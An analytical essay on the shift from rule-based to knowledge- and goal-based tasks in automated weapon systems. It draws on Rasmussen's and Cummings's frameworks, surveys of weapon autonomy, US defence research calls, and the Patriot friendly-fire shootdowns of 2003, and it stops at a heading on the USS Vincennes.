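# The shift from rule-based to knowledge- and goal-based tasks for AI in weapon systems

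## The four kinds of task and what it means to delegate them

Militaries delegated tasks in weapon systems to machines long before anyone argued about military artificial intelligence (AI). A guided missile steers itself onto its target, and the computer of an air-defence battery can apply stored rules about when to fire. Armed forces now also use software that recognises objects in drone footage, recommends targets to a headquarters or drafts plans of attack. People often describe this change as a shift from machines following rules to machines exercising judgement. That description may be right, but it combines several claims, and people who use it often mean different ones.

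Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these tasks comes from human factors, the branch of engineering concerned with how people work alongside machines. The basic notion is delegation, which means giving a function to a machine, whether or not a person can still approve or stop the result. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation similarly, as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. Neither definition depends on how hard the function is. An autopilot that holds an aircraft level and a program that picks out buildings to bomb both meet these definitions, so distinguishing them requires further terms.

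### Rasmussen's three levels

Those terms come from *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), which Jens Rasmussen of the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark wrote about the operators of large industrial plants. These plants run automatically in normal conditions, and people staff them partly to handle states nobody foresaw, so a designer needs to know how people behave both in routine work and when the routine breaks down. Rasmussen distinguished three levels of behavior.

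Skill-based behaviour is smooth sensory-motor action that needs no conscious attention once a person has formed the intention. A cyclist, for example, generally cannot explain how he rides. Rasmussen thought that the body uses an internal model to control fast movements in advance, because the senses are too slow to correct them midway. Machines usually get the same result through feedback, with a controller that continuously compares the actual state with the desired one and corrects the error. Keeping an aircraft level is a skill-based task for both a pilot and an autopilot.

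At the rule-based level, a person applies a stored procedure of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The procedure may come from experience, instructions or earlier problem-solving. Often the person never states the goal, because the familiar situation is enough to trigger the rule. These rules condense what worked in the past, and they work only as long as the surroundings behave as they did then.

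Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored rule fits. The person has to state the goal explicitly, use a mental model of the situation to predict what different plans would do, and compare the predictions with the goal. Rasmussen calls performance at this level "goal-controlled". In his account, routine activity is also oriented towards a goal, but stored rules control it.

His best illustration is a flow meter on a control panel, where an operator can use the same reading in three ways. An operator who is holding the flow at a set point treats the needle as a signal and continuously corrects the deviation. The operator treats it as a sign when following a rule, such as recalibrating the meter if it shows a flow while the valve is shut. If the meter shows the same flow after recalibration, the operator has to treat the reading as a symbol and reason about what in the pipework could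 produce it, such as a leak.

People get into trouble when they move from signs to symbols. Rasmussen quotes testimony that operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant gave to the US Congress after the 1979 accident. One said that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, and that the procedure covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another described the crew trying to determine which procedure to follow when none existed for what was happening. Chris Johnson's University of Glasgow lecture slides, *Rasmussen*, list misclassifying the situation and applying the wrong rule as the typical errors of rule-based work. At the knowledge-based level, the typical errors come from incomplete or incorrect knowledge.

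The levels describe how a job is performed, so the same job can move between them. Rasmussen says that the boundary between skill and rule is not sharp and depends on training and attention. A student pilot may have to think through a landing that an experienced one does by feel. Similarly, the level of "recognising an aircraft" depends on how familiar the aircraft is and on what the observer does to recognise it, which becomes important once the observer is a machine.

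### Cummings's ordering by uncertainty

Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, brought these levels into the debate on autonomous weapons. Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, takes her examples from the cockpit. Flying the aircraft is skill-based, and pilots spend most of their training learning to read the instruments and adjust the controls quickly. When a fire light comes on, the pilot first stabilises the aircraft, which is skill-based, and then looks up the correct procedure in the manual, which is rule-based. Rules are harder to apply when several failures occur together, because somebody has to interpret the procedures.

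Cummings's example of knowledge-based reasoning is US Airways Flight 1549, which lost both engines to a bird strike after taking off from New York in 2009. The captain had to judge whether the aircraft could reach a nearby airport or should land on the Hudson River. He chose the river, and all 155 people on board survived. Cummings writes that no autopilot could have responded that way then or in 2017.

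Above knowledge she adds a fourth level, expertise. Experts assess a situation quickly and choose an action without comparing every alternative, since doing so takes too long in a time-critical setting such as weapons release. Her figure, reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (Cummings, Roff and colleagues, 2018), also adds an axis for uncertainty, which rises from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise. As it rises, the advantage shifts from computers to humans.

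*Informing Autonomous System Design* (Cummings, 2018) presents the framework in the figure as a design aid for people from different technical backgrounds who must divide functions between autonomous systems and human decision makers. The framework has no unit of uncertainty, which leaves room for a circular argument. Cummings's 2017 paper discusses Watson, the IBM computer that many people then thought reasoned better than humans, and sets it aside because it worked where uncertainty was low. She may well be right about Watson, but anyone can say the same after any machine succeeds, and then nothing could count against the framework. A fair test has to fix the level of a task before looking at how well the machine did.

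Cummings also distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones, a distinction that is easy to confuse with a legal or political one. In her usage, an automated system follows if–then–else rules and always gives the same output for the same input, unless something fails. An autonomous system reasons probabilistically, making a best guess from its sensor data, and its behaviour may vary even when the input does not. The term "autonomous weapon system", however, usually means a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A battery that fires by fixed rules without human intervention is therefore autonomous in the weapons sense but only automated in Cummings's, while software that makes a best guess at what a photograph shows and then waits for an analyst is autonomous only in hers.

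### The claim of 2017

Cummings used this framework to argue that computers and AI can be superior to humans at some skill-based and rule-based tasks, but that humans are superior when a situation requires judgement and knowledge under significant uncertainty. She added that no autonomous system then in operation could independently perform knowledge-based or expert reasoning.

She illustrated the contrast with two missions. A drone could probably hit a static target on a military installation, and many countries already had missiles that could do so. But she said that a drone hunting an individual could not at the time establish from live imagery that it had found the right person and that its weapon would kill nobody else. She thought a system that could decide whether a specific target met the criteria for weapons release was still several years away.

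She gives two kinds of reason for the claim. The first is measured performance. One image-recognition program was right 15.8 per cent of the time across some 22,000 categories of object, and others reached 60 to 70 per cent across 1,000 categories. Those results date from 2012 and 2014, so they cannot support a claim about machines today. The second reason is that algorithms built from data are brittle. She argues that there is no guarantee they will detect a new pattern, or even a scenario slightly different from the familiar ones. Better scores on familiar pictures do not by themselves show that this problem has been solved.

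Her later work keeps to the second reason. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) attributes failures of such systems partly to their lack of contextual reasoning. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) argues that generative AI should be kept out of weapon control until engineers can model and predict its hallucinations. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or plans from patterns in its training data, and hallucinations are false outputs it presents as fact. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026) again finds poor handling of uncertainty and no reliable reasoning, though for AI-enabled weapons in general Cummings prefers strict testing to an outright ban.

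Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe rapid development in AI-augmented weapon systems and command networks. This bears on the remark about what was in operation in 2017, but much less on the comparison between people and machines. An army's use of a machine for a task that calls for judgement does not show that the machine does it well, because the army may use it because it is cheap or because radio jamming has cut off the operator. Evidence of competence is also hard to find, since militaries are not open about the performance problems of the AI they deploy, as Cummings observes in the 2026 paper.

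### Goals as instructions

The fourth kind of task, the goal-based task, cuts across Rasmussen's levels. A person gives the system a goal and some limits, and the system chooses the means and sometimes the targets. A person who orders "Hit these coordinates" has already chosen the target, whereas "Destroy any air-defence radar in this valley during the next hour, and keep out of the town" lets the system choose which radars to attack, when in that hour, and how.

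"Knowledge-based" describes the reasoning a situation requires, while "goal-based" describes how much an instruction leaves open. A task can be one without being the other, although Rasmussen's phrase "goal-controlled" can make the terms seem equivalent. Route-finding, for example, can be goal-based without being knowledge-based. Cummings calls navigation "very rule-based" because, once someone has set the destination, traffic rules and vehicle dynamics define the best path objectively. The system chooses its own means of reaching the goal, but where the map is good and obstacles are few, it never has to reason beyond its rules. Conversely, suppose an analyst asks a program only whether the man in an image is a particular commander and whether he is alone. The program has no latitude about means, but there may be no stored rule that settles the question.

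Another difference is that Rasmussen's operator forms the goal himself, from an analysis of the environment and his own overall aims, whereas in a goal-based task someone else sets the goal and delegates the rest. Someone writing a rule has to foresee the situations in which it will apply, while someone setting a goal has to foresee the unwanted ways of reaching it, which is quite possibly harder.

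Almost any machine has a goal in some sense, so calling a task goal-based is useful only if the machine has a real choice of means. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of AI as a system that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives" and can learn from data. It rejects a rival definition, under which AI is a system that does the right thing according to an objective people supply, partly because a toaster would qualify. A thermostat raises the same problem, because it has a target temperature but essentially one way to reach it. A weapon that is allowed to choose among three approach routes has some latitude, but much less than one that is allowed to choose what to attack.

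### Four stages, and one interception

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead divide automation by stage of work. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action, or carry the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent, so a single rating of how automated a weapon is hides important differences between the stages.

The interception of an unidentified aircraft shows how stage and level combine. Suppose that an aircraft approaches a country's airspace without answering the radio.

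| Step | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A radar follows the aircraft | Gathering | Skill |
| Controllers call it, query its transponder and look for a flight plan | Gathering | Rule |
| Finding no match, they label it unidentified | Analysing | Rule |
| They send up fighters because it has crossed a set line | Choosing | Rule |
| The pilots fly an intercept course | Acting | Skill, with rules for the route |
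| The pilots compare its shape and markings with known types | Analysing | Rule, if the type is familiar |
| Someone works out what the aircraft is doing there | Analysing | Knowledge |
| A commander decides whether to escort it, warn it, force it down or shoot | Choosing | Knowledge and expertise |
| If the order is to shoot, a missile homes in | Acting | Skill |

The final stage is lethal but among the easiest to automate, because steering onto a target that somebody has already chosen is a feedback problem. The hard part comes earlier, in working out what the aircraft is doing, because an airliner with a dead radio, a lost private pilot, a hijacked jet and a bomber testing the defences could all produce much the same radar track for several minutes. Someone has to imagine what each would do next and look for evidence that would distinguish them.

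The same interception could also become a goal-based task. A commander might tell a system to keep unidentified aircraft out of a zone until morning and never to fire on a civil aircraft. The system would then decide which aircraft to approach, in which order and what to use. It would also perform the steps that require knowledge.

### Function, method and authority

The labels "autonomous" and "AI-enabled" tend to combine three things that vary independently: which of a weapon's functions a machine has taken over, whether the machine performs that function by judgement or by something simpler, and who has authority over the result.

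The function is the easiest to establish, at least in principle. "AI selects the targets" might mean that software marks vehicles in a video (analysing), ranks a list of buildings (choosing) or releases a weapon (acting). *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the essay in which Cummings proposed that people certify such weapons, describes dividing these functions between people and machines as ordinary work for control engineers, and says that even the designers are often unsure where the boundary lies between what humans and machines do well.

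Method takes more care. Rasmussen noted that an operator can identify the state of a plant in at least three ways: by recognising a specific symptom, by looking up the readings in a decision table, or by diagnosis, reasoning about how the plant works. Under ordinary conditions, all three may give the same answer. In the interception, a programmer could replace trying to understand the intruder with a rule that labels anything silent, fast and descending as hostile. The program would then perform the function of judging intent without reasoning about intent, and it would apply the same rule to the airliner with the dead radio as to the bomber.

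Machine learning complicates this because nobody writes the rule. Military decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend targets or plans while a person formally decides, go back to the 1970s. Wood and colleagues recount that the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, and that developers have since moved from writing rules by hand to training systems on data. A trained system does not follow an if–then procedure that anyone could read out, but that does not mean it reasons from a model of the situation. A program that has learned what tanks look like from many pictures seems closest to Rasmussen's recognition of a symptom.

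Cummings is not quite consistent here. Her 2017 paper describes knowledge-based reasoning as probabilistic and says that humans and computers both guess from incomplete information, but a slide by Cummings (2024) states that "probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty". The two claims are compatible if judgement involves more than guessing, such as noticing when past frequencies are not a guide to the situation. On that reading, a system can be autonomous in her sense, because it estimates probabilities, without doing any knowledge-based work.

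Rasmussen, writing about computer models of human thought, held that successful performance does not validate a model and that only tests of its limits and errors can. The same applies to weapon systems. A system could score highly on typical targets by using either judgement or a substitute for it, so an outsider trying to tell which it uses needs to test it on unusual cases, such as a decoy, an unfamiliar type of vehicle, or an ambulance when the training data contained only trucks.

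The authority a person keeps over the system is also separate from the method the system uses. A person may have to approve each engagement, may only be able to stop one, or may have no say after switching the system on. Having an officer check the result does not improve the rule about silent, fast, descending aircraft, but it gives someone the chance to notice that the aircraft is an airliner.

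Whether the officer takes that chance depends partly on the work that remains after delegation. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The remaining work is often supervisory control, in which a person monitors machines that otherwise run themselves and occasionally instructs them. The introduction to the volume by Cummings and colleagues points out that a machine-learning system monitoring sensors for an arms-control treaty would never get tired or bored. It also proposes that human specialists oversee and correct the system, but these specialists can get tired and bored.

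Three terms describe what goes wrong with such people. Vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch, a natural worry for the bored operators of uncrewed aircraft. Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works, and critics have accused Patriot air-defence crews of it. Automation bias is following a machine's recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), trace both monitoring failures and biased decisions to over-reliance on automation, which they call misuse. In the interception, a complacent controller fails to look at the track while the system handles it. A controller with automation bias sees the word "hostile" on the screen and approves the shot without asking about the radio.

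## What surveys of weapon systems show about which functions were automated

A list of what each weapon does by itself should show whether militaries have moved from delegating rule-based tasks to delegating tasks that call for judgement. Researchers compiled two such lists in 2016 and 2017. Both predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a description of current arsenals.

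### The SIPRI dataset

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armaments from open sources, compiled the larger list. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes 381 systems from twelve large arms-producing countries, about a third of them still under development. A system qualified if it did something by itself in at least one of five areas: moving, targeting, gathering intelligence, working with other systems or troops, and managing its own condition. Of the 381 systems, 175 were armed and 195 were unarmed, and the researchers could not establish the status of the other 11. They included unarmed robots because a military might later arm them.

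Mobility was the most common area of automation, with 277 systems. Targeting followed with 154, then intelligence with 56, cooperation with 55 and self-management with 42. The self-management figure is probably too low, since sales brochures and newspapers seldom mention that a system can diagnose its own faults.

But among the 175 armed systems, more had an autonomous targeting function (130) than an autonomous mobility function (83). This is partly because air-defence systems automate only targeting. The overall finding that autonomy in military systems is mostly for movement therefore largely reflects unarmed robots.

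The 154 "targeting" systems also differed widely in how much they delegated to the machine. Of these, 50 helped a person who decided whether to fire, 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement, and 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed, that passed target information to others. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not tell whether the remaining 31 could fire by themselves. Most of the 49 systems that could attack without direct human involvement defended ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, generally under human supervision, and used their autonomous mode only when a person would have been too slow.

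The software behind these functions was fairly simple. Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s and, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, had relied on the same principle ever since. The program compares sensor data with a library of stored signatures. It typically identifies a tank by its shape and height, and a submarine by its sound. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons that used such software to detect people, and they could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian. False detections increased in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds. Machine learning had the potential to improve recognition, but as of 2017 it had been used for this purpose only in experiments.

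As of October 2017, no deployed system could analyse a scene well enough to pick out suspicious behaviour. The best vision programs could recognise that someone was running but could not determine why. Swarms, in which many machines coordinate towards a common goal, existed only as development projects and demonstrations. In a 2016 US Navy exercise, for example, 13 boats worked together to surround and harass a vessel while one person supervised them.

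### Roff's survey

Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, compiled the other list after the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for more data on the weapons that states were using and developing. Delegates to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had kept returning to the same two or three examples. According to *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), Roff took the five largest arms exporters (Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany), identified their main manufacturers, and examined the 284 systems from those manufacturers that the five countries had deployed. For each system, she recorded which of about 20 capabilities it had, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing.

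Roff grouped the capabilities into three indices: self-mobility (movement), self-direction (target identification) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few, if any, had capabilities for self-determination.

Roff's list includes guided munitions, which Boulanin and Verbruggen left out of SIPRI's because mapping them would have been a study in itself. Her list covers missiles such as the Brimstone, according to *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), a note by Article 36, the advocacy organisation that worked with her. This fills an important gap because homing was the first targeting function that engineers automated. *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, a Popular Science article on the survey, quotes Roff's definition of homing as a weapon's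 capability "to direct itself to follow an identified target". Homing weapons are older than the homing missiles that the article dates to the 1960s. The Mk-24, an air-dropped torpedo that steered towards the sound of its target, entered combat in 1943. The think tank CNAS (2021) describes it as the first mass-produced US weapon with autonomous functions in engaging targets.

Israel was not among Roff's five exporters, so anyone relying on her selection rule alone could miss the clearest offensive example of the period. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four operational loitering weapons (munitions that circle over an area looking for something to attack) that could find, track and strike targets entirely by themselves, and Israel made all four.

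### The functions sorted by kind of task

Neither team used Rasmussen's levels, but their descriptions are detailed enough to sort most functions by the kind of task that the machine performed.

| Function | How systems performed it around 2017 | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Homing | Followed a stored signal or signature | Skill |
| Navigation | Mostly flew between coordinates that a person had entered | Skill, with rules for the route |
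| Target identification | Compared sensor data with stored signatures | Rule |
| Prioritising targets | Ranked them by criteria fixed in advance | Rule |
| Hunting for a type of target in a set area | Searched, matched and attacked; four operational loitering weapons | Goal, pursued by rules |
| Working out what a person intends | No deployed system did this | Knowledge |
| Setting goals and making plans | Few systems, if any | Goal or knowledge, depending on the case |

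Prioritising targets and firing at them can require little judgement, as in the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, is on course to hit the ship, and is moving at a speed within set limits. Firing based on these checks is a rule-based task, even when no person approves the shot.

Loitering weapons complicate the idea of a steady progression from rules to goals. Israel's Harpy belongs to the first generation, which was under development in the late 1980s and early 1990s. People choose the area in advance, and the weapon flies there, searches for radar emissions and dives onto a radar it finds. Its task is goal-based in a narrow sense because it has some choice of target, although it identifies the radar by a stored signature. Militaries were therefore delegating goal-based tasks well before machine learning was good enough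 to perform them. Germany, Britain and the United States also began developing loitering weapons that could attack autonomously, but all three stopped, partly because of cost and technical trouble and partly because letting the weapon do the targeting was controversial. The US Air Force was also reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

The surveys indicate that, over several decades, machines took over more of the steps that lead to an attack, beginning with steering and later including identifying targets, ranking them and, in a few cases, searching for them. The functions became more consequential, but the methods remained skill- and rule-based. The surveys contain almost no evidence that fielded weapons had begun to do knowledge-based work by 2017.

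In an article that Conn quotes, Roff describes a push for better target identification and for learning, and writes that systems will need to be "tasked with more things and vaguer tasks". This amounts to predicting a move towards goal-based tasks, since a vaguer task leaves more decisions to the machine. The prediction is about newer systems, though, and her index of self-determination would be an awkward way to check it. The index combines planning with communication, so a missile might score higher after engineers fitted a better data link, even if it had no more choice than before.

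### What the US military asked researchers for

Lists of existing weapons lag behind what militaries want, so calls for research proposals might reveal a change of direction sooner. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied such calls from the US Department of Defense. They started with 46,175 funding calls from a government website, kept the 9,292 from the department, and discarded everything that was not a PDF, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used search software, a program that grouped successive editions of the same call, and a statistical topic model to choose documents for close reading. They did not count how often the department requested each function, and they present their findings as indicative.

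The clearest change they found concerns deep learning, the form of machine learning behind most modern image recognition. Until about 2020, the calls treated it as unsuitable for military problems. One from 2018 refers to its "crippling fragility", and several barred applicants from using it. Later calls describe AI as inevitable while acknowledging many of the same weaknesses. One from 2021 predicts that autonomous systems will carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, but also notes that deep learning offers few guarantees about how a system will behave.

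The tasks themselves changed much less. In March 2010 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military technology, asked for a "smart camera" that could report on activity in an area, infer things it had not seen and predict what people would do next. If a man carried an object into a building and came out without it, the camera should infer that he had left it inside. If a boy walked towards a soldier with an object, it should predict that he would probably hand it over. These tasks are knowledge-based. Seven years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that no deployed system could detect suspicious behaviour.

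In September 2022 DARPA issued a call with similar aims, but this time wanted the machine to learn in collaboration with a human analyst. Widder and colleagues suggest that DARPA may have been acknowledging the limits of the 2010 approach. Other recent calls come very close to the definitions of knowledge-based and goal-based tasks. One from 2021 seeks machines that can "respond to events not predicted at design time". Another, from 2022, links trust in an autonomous system to its ability to perform "an underspecified task", but acknowledges that high levels of autonomy "remain elusive".

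Agencies request research on what they do not yet have, so a repeated request is, if anything, evidence that earlier projects fell short. The ambition is also older than these documents. Boulanin and Verbruggen recount that the United States began a billion-dollar programme in 1983 to develop machine intelligence for military use, and ended it ten years later partly because it seemed unlikely to produce the general intelligence its planners had wanted. Around 2020, confidence in a method seems to have changed more than the wish to delegate judgement. This conclusion applies mainly to research. In 2022 basic and applied research together made up less than a tenth of the department's research and development spending. Most of the money went to prototypes and operational systems, and calls to academics reveal much less about those.

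### What a count would have to measure

Later accounts suggest that some of the 2017 findings are out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine, but says nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy "despite the marketing noise". Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a review by a coalition that campaigns against such weapons, reports more producers in more countries, with China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe more prominent than before. Wider production is important for arms control, but it does not show a shift in the kind of task, because many companies could be adding the same function, such as waypoint navigation.

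The SIPRI figures cannot establish a trend because the list includes only systems with an autonomous function. One can calculate from them the share of listed systems that automated targeting, but not the share of all weapons that did, or whether that share was rising. Measuring change would require applying the same selection rules at two or more dates and including weapons that automate nothing.

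Definitions can also change the totals a great deal. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that could engage targets autonomously under human supervision. Two years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted at least 89 with automatic air-defence systems, including models dating from the 1950s. The difference probably comes mostly from what each pair of researchers counted, since it is unlikely that some 60 countries bought their first such weapon in between.

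Both surveys also count weapon models, so a prototype counts as much as a weapon that an army fires every day. Suppose an army has ten types of munition, and the number with on-board target recognition rises from two to six over ten years. The share of models with this function has tripled, but if those six types account for one strike in a hundred, very little has changed on the battlefield. A single cheap drone that carries out most of the army's strikes could change a great deal while adding only one line to the dataset.

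Even a count of strikes could mislead, because many weapons have more than one mode. The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, can attack by itself or with a person supervising. When Azerbaijan used it against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, its forces reportedly kept a human in the loop, so those strikes were not autonomous attacks, although SIPRI correctly lists the Harop as capable of them.

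The sources add errors that overstate some systems' capabilities and understate others'. Boulanin and Verbruggen used company websites, press releases and YouTube videos as well as interviews and scientific articles. They looked for at least three independent sources for each system and graded how reliable the information was, but they struggled to verify the details for many systems. A manufacturer has a reason to exaggerate what its product can do by itself, while an army may prefer to keep a capability secret. These errors do not necessarily cancel out.

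The method a system uses to perform a function is the hardest thing to count. A program that matches stored templates and one that reasons about what a vehicle is doing in a particular place would both appear under "target identification", and a manufacturer's description may not reveal the difference. Showing a shift to knowledge-based tasks would therefore require both records of actual engagements and tests on unusual cases. The records would have to include which steps the machine performed, in which mode, and what choices the operator's instructions left to it. Those records alone could be enough to show a shift to goal-based tasks.

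## Patriot air defence: automatic firing rules and complacent crews

Some of the engagement records that the surveys lacked are public for Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, first fielded in January 1984. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the inquiries that followed described what the software had done and what the crews knew when they fired.

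### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a small crew. When the radar detects an object, the computer starts a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. It classifies the object by comparing its flight profile with stored criteria for different kinds of aircraft and missile. The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which the transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators see the computer's results as icons on a screen.

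Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes the remaining steps in *Patriot Wars*. The crew is supposed to add information from outside the battery and decide whether the object is a valid target under the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The interceptor then steers itself towards the target, although the operator can still abort it in flight.

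In Rasmussen's terms, the classification is rule-based and the interceptor's homing is skill-based. Deciding whether an object really is what the icon indicates can be knowledge-based, and the crew has to do it. In automatic mode, the missile launches even if nobody has made that judgement, and the software is no better at making it.

Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the engagement while the software runs it. The operator can stop a shot but do little else.

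### Speed as a reason to delegate

The case for automatic fire is that crews may not have time to approve each shot. Suppose a ballistic missile is descending at 1.5 kilometres per second and the radar detects it 120 kilometres away. It will land in 80 seconds, and the interceptor must launch well before then. If eight missiles arrive together, a crew that handles them one at a time has less than ten seconds for each. Hawley, who is generally critical of the automatic mode, accepts that the details of such an engagement are too complex and fast for people to control directly, and that a mass attack would overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every step.

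Warships have even less time, because an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds. This is why the Phalanx gun fires by fixed rules. Aegis, which controls the radar and missiles on many US cruisers and destroyers, also uses preset rules for this reason, but at longer range. It tracks many objects at once and can engage those that meet conditions the crew has set in advance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among systems fielded for decades that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

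This argument applies to missiles, but aircraft usually leave more time, and many are friendly or civilian. In studies for the Army before 1984, Hawley and his colleagues found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because the software was too "brittle" for unusual or ambiguous situations.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted the software for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's planners could tolerate a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode at all.

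In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very confident in the system after the war. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, and the Army did not act on it. Over the following years, the Army shortened crew training and staffed the batteries with less experienced people.

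During that war, an automation failure also stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia from firing at a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran without a restart. *Machine Failing* (2024) points out that engineers understood the fault and already had a fix, and blames poor contact between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote the software.

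### The shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's task in the 2003 war was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. But crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions.

On the night of 22 March, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, its flight path matched a Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that these criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, when the battery needed criteria only for those that Iraq might have.

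The crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The IFF query brought no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Ministry of Defence named the two dead airmen as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the sequence from classification to destruction took three minutes.

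Several things that might have corrected the mistake were missing or broken. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned its crew. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board of inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder.

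The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. This complicates the argument from speed. The crew believed they had a minute to act because the software had labelled the track as a missile. The Tornado was returning home and posed no threat, so the classification error also created the time pressure that kept anyone from noticing the error.

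A person decided to launch at the Tornado, but in practice the crew checked whether the track met the conditions in their rules, as the software had already done. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The software and the crew had both performed a rule-based task correctly, but nobody asked the knowledge-based question of whether an Iraqi missile was a plausible explanation for this track.

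Hawley writes that after this, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which would give people a second look. In a separate incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot had mistaken for an enemy one, but nobody died.

On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how this happened. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor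 switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the Hornet.

*Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) summarises Central Command's account, which gives people a larger role. One battery mistook the Hornet for a missile and notified the command centre, which also logged it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two launches. The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake.

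Hawley's account suggests that the crew needed to understand what the automatic mode would do once a launcher was ready, whereas Central Command's suggests that they needed evidence from something other than another Patriot. The accounts also differ on the aftermath. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley considered unfair and a product of hindsight, while a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

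Patriot nevertheless did well at its assigned task. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles, eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. Patriot wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, which is only about one for every 20,000 sorties but nearly a fifth of the system's eleven engagements.

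When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even a very low error rate produces a large share of wrong targets. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each observation had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a wrongful launch, a few shootdowns would be expected. The Board concluded that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

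### The USS Vincennes

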